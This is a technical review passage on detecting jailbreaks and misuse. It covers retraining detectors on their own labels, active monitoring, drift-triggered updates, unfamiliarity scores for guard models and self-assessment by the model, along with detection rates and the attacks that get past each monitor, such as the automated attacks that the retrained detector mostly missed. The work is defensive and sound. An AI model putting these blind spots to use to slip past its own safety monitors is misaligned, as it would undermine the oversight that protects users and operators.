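*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a detector can keep up with new jailbreaks by retraining on its own decisions. The dataset covers February to December 2023 and has 19,650 harmless prompts from WildChat and about 3,900 jailbreaks. All the jailbreaks were written by people, and each works with many different harmful requests.

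The detector is a fine-tuned Llama model with three billion parameters. Piet and colleagues trained it on the first month, using correct labels. Each week after that, the current detector labelled the new prompts, and the team added them to the training data and trained the next version. These are the detection rates over the whole test period:

| Method | At 1% false alarms | At 0.1% false alarms |
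|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Weekly retraining on its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Weekly retraining on correct labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

Without retraining, the share of missed jailbreaks rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. Retraining on the detector's own labels removed nearly all of the misses and worked as well as retraining on prompts that were all labelled by hand. It also made results more consistent: at a 0.1% false-alarm rate, the margin of variation across ten training runs was two points for the fixed detector and 0.06 points for the self-labelled one.

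The self-labelling method depends on having enough correct labels at the start. With only one week of them, the detector could not reach a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 97.5% of positives when retrained weekly, slightly less than a detector that was never retrained. It did worse when retrained less often.

Attempts to reduce the computation were disappointing too. Retraining only on the half of the data that the detector was least sure about gave a detection rate of 97.8% at 1% false alarms, compared with 99.8% for all the data. A model about a third of the size improved from 93.5% to 94.6% when retrained on its own labels, but reached 99.7% with correct ones. The method therefore mainly saves human labelling, while the computation it needs grows as each week's prompts join the training set.

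The dataset also favours this method. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from 76 templates, each combined with many different requests, and the team sampled them according to their popularity on a website. A template that the detector caught one week often came back the next. Real jailbreaks may be more varied.

Self-labelling can't help with an attack that the detector doesn't recognise at all, because the detector labels it harmless. Piet and colleagues tested this with prompts from two automated attack methods that were absent from their data. Among the prompts that got a harmful answer, the retrained detector caught 10% from one method and 14% from the other.

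A second system, called active monitoring, was built for such cases. It looks for prompts that received a harmful answer, replaces the harmful request inside each one with ten others, and checks whether the model answers those too. It caught 51% and 79% of the successful prompts from the two automated methods. On the main dataset, it caught 95.9% of successful jailbreaks at a 1% false-alarm rate.

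Active monitoring needs no training or labels, but each suspicious prompt takes one extra model call to separate out the request and ten more to test the replacements. It also acts only after the model has answered. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to find new attacks, which analysts can add to the main detector's training data.

### Detecting when an update is needed

Retraining every week may be wasteful if little has changed. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) proposed a system that updates a toxicity detector when any of several monitors crosses a limit. One monitor compares the character sequences in old and new text. Others track the detector's uncertainty, its average score and the share of texts it flags. Two more track attacks on identity groups and the share of all texts that are toxic but that the detector misses.

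In the first test, Xin and colleagues trained a detector on older comments from the Civil Comments dataset and ran it on comments from 2017. The text comparison stayed well below its limit, but the monitors for identity attacks and missed toxic texts both crossed theirs. They conclude that a general measure of change can overlook changes that matter for safety.

However, both monitors that reacted used labels that came with the dataset, and no monitor that works without labels crossed its limit. An operator without freshly labelled comments would have received no warning, so regularly labelling a small random sample still seems necessary.

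When a monitor raises an alert, the system updates the detector with 800 examples. More than half are toxic texts that the detector is likely to miss, and the rest are harmless texts with high scores and texts that the detector classifies with low confidence. The update changes only a small set of added weights, so it needs little computation. The system needs more than 800 labelled texts, because it uses the labels to select the examples. In the second test, it used a labelled pool of 3,000 texts, half for selecting examples and half for setting the threshold.

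That test moved a detector from Jigsaw's toxic comments to DynaHate, the entries that Vidgen and colleagues' annotators wrote to fool their detector. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the published figures:

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 71.1% | 85.2% |
| False-alarm rate | about 63% | about 71% |
| Accuracy | 55.7% | 60.1% |
| Macro F1 | 0.533 | 0.534 |

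The detector caught many more toxic texts but also flagged more harmless ones. The bootstrap interval for the change in macro F1 runs from −0.008 to 0.011, so macro F1 may not have improved.

The higher detection rate may also be due in large part to the threshold. Xin and colleagues set every threshold to reach 85% detection, but they used Jigsaw texts for the old detector and DynaHate texts for the updated one. Resetting the old detector's threshold on DynaHate could have raised its detection rate to about 85% without any retraining. They don't report that comparison, so we can't tell from the table how much the 800 examples helped.

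The result on Civil Comments is more encouraging. Detection rose from 84.5% to 87.8% and accuracy from 81.5% to 83.3%, which implies that false alarms did not increase.

### Adding a detector for unfamiliar input

A guard model may give a low score to a harmful conversation simply because it has seen nothing like it. Feng and colleagues therefore combined their guard models with detectors that measure how unusual a conversation is:

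combined score = guard score + λ · unfamiliarity score

They chose the largest λ that did not lower detection of familiar harmful conversations, so the method needs no examples of the new failures.

They measured unfamiliarity in two main ways. One was perplexity, using a language model trained on the harmless training conversations. The other was Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a conversation's activations lie from those of the harmless training conversations, taking into account how much the activations normally vary in each direction. These are the results for the guard model built on Gemma 2 9B, with thresholds that flag 1% of familiar harmless conversations:

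| Monitor | Average detection rate | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| With both | 45.7% | 97.8% |

The combination with both measures raised detection of jailbreaks from 46.3% to 70.0%, but it still caught less than 3% of the conversations in each of three other test sets. The average gain was also smaller at a stricter threshold of 0.5% false alarms, where average detection rose only from 33.7% to 35.5%.

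Mahalanobis distance takes little extra computation because it uses activations that the guard model already produces. Its main drawback is false alarms, since a harmless conversation can be just as unfamiliar as a harmful one. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the reference data cut that false-alarm rate from 98.4% to 7.6% without lowering average detection. But an operator has to notice each new kind of harmless traffic before correcting for it, so these detectors are better suited to sending conversations for review than to blocking them. Perplexity gave more than half of the gain with far fewer false alarms, although it requires running a second language model.

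### When another model supplies the labels

Operators of large services can't have people label all their traffic, so they often compare a detector that uses little compute with a more capable one. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example, Anthropic's "self-assessment". After Claude answers a user, the system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation. The assessment covers whether the request might be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused.

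The method takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation and stored the results, so it only has to read the short instruction and write a few words. On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Zhang and colleagues say that since June it has also revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. Anthropic uses it as one layer among several.

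The 78% figure measures agreement with the stronger classifier, which can differ from the share of harmful conversations caught. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful conversations, and the stronger classifier flags 800 of them along with 50 harmless ones. A detector that matches 78% of those 850 flags could catch as few as 61% of the harmful conversations or as many as 86%, depending on which flags it matches and how many of the 200 harmful conversations missed by the stronger classifier it catches.

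Agreement is still useful for deciding whether a cheap detector can replace an expensive one, or for noticing that an update has made the cheap one worse. But it can't reveal harmful conversations that both detectors miss, which may be common if the two had similar training. And if the expensive detector's labels are also used to calculate the false-alarm rate, a harmful conversation that only the cheap detector catches will count as a false alarm.

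Human labels on a small sample can correct for some of this. An operator can group conversations by whether both models, only one or neither flagged them, then have people label a random sample from each group. Multiplying the harmful share of each sample by the size of its group gives an estimate of how many harmful conversations the group contains, and the true detection rate can be estimated from those counts. The group that neither model flagged is the hardest to measure, because it is by far the largest and contains very little harm. If one in 1,000 of its conversations is harmful, a sample of 1,000 will contain about one harmful conversation.
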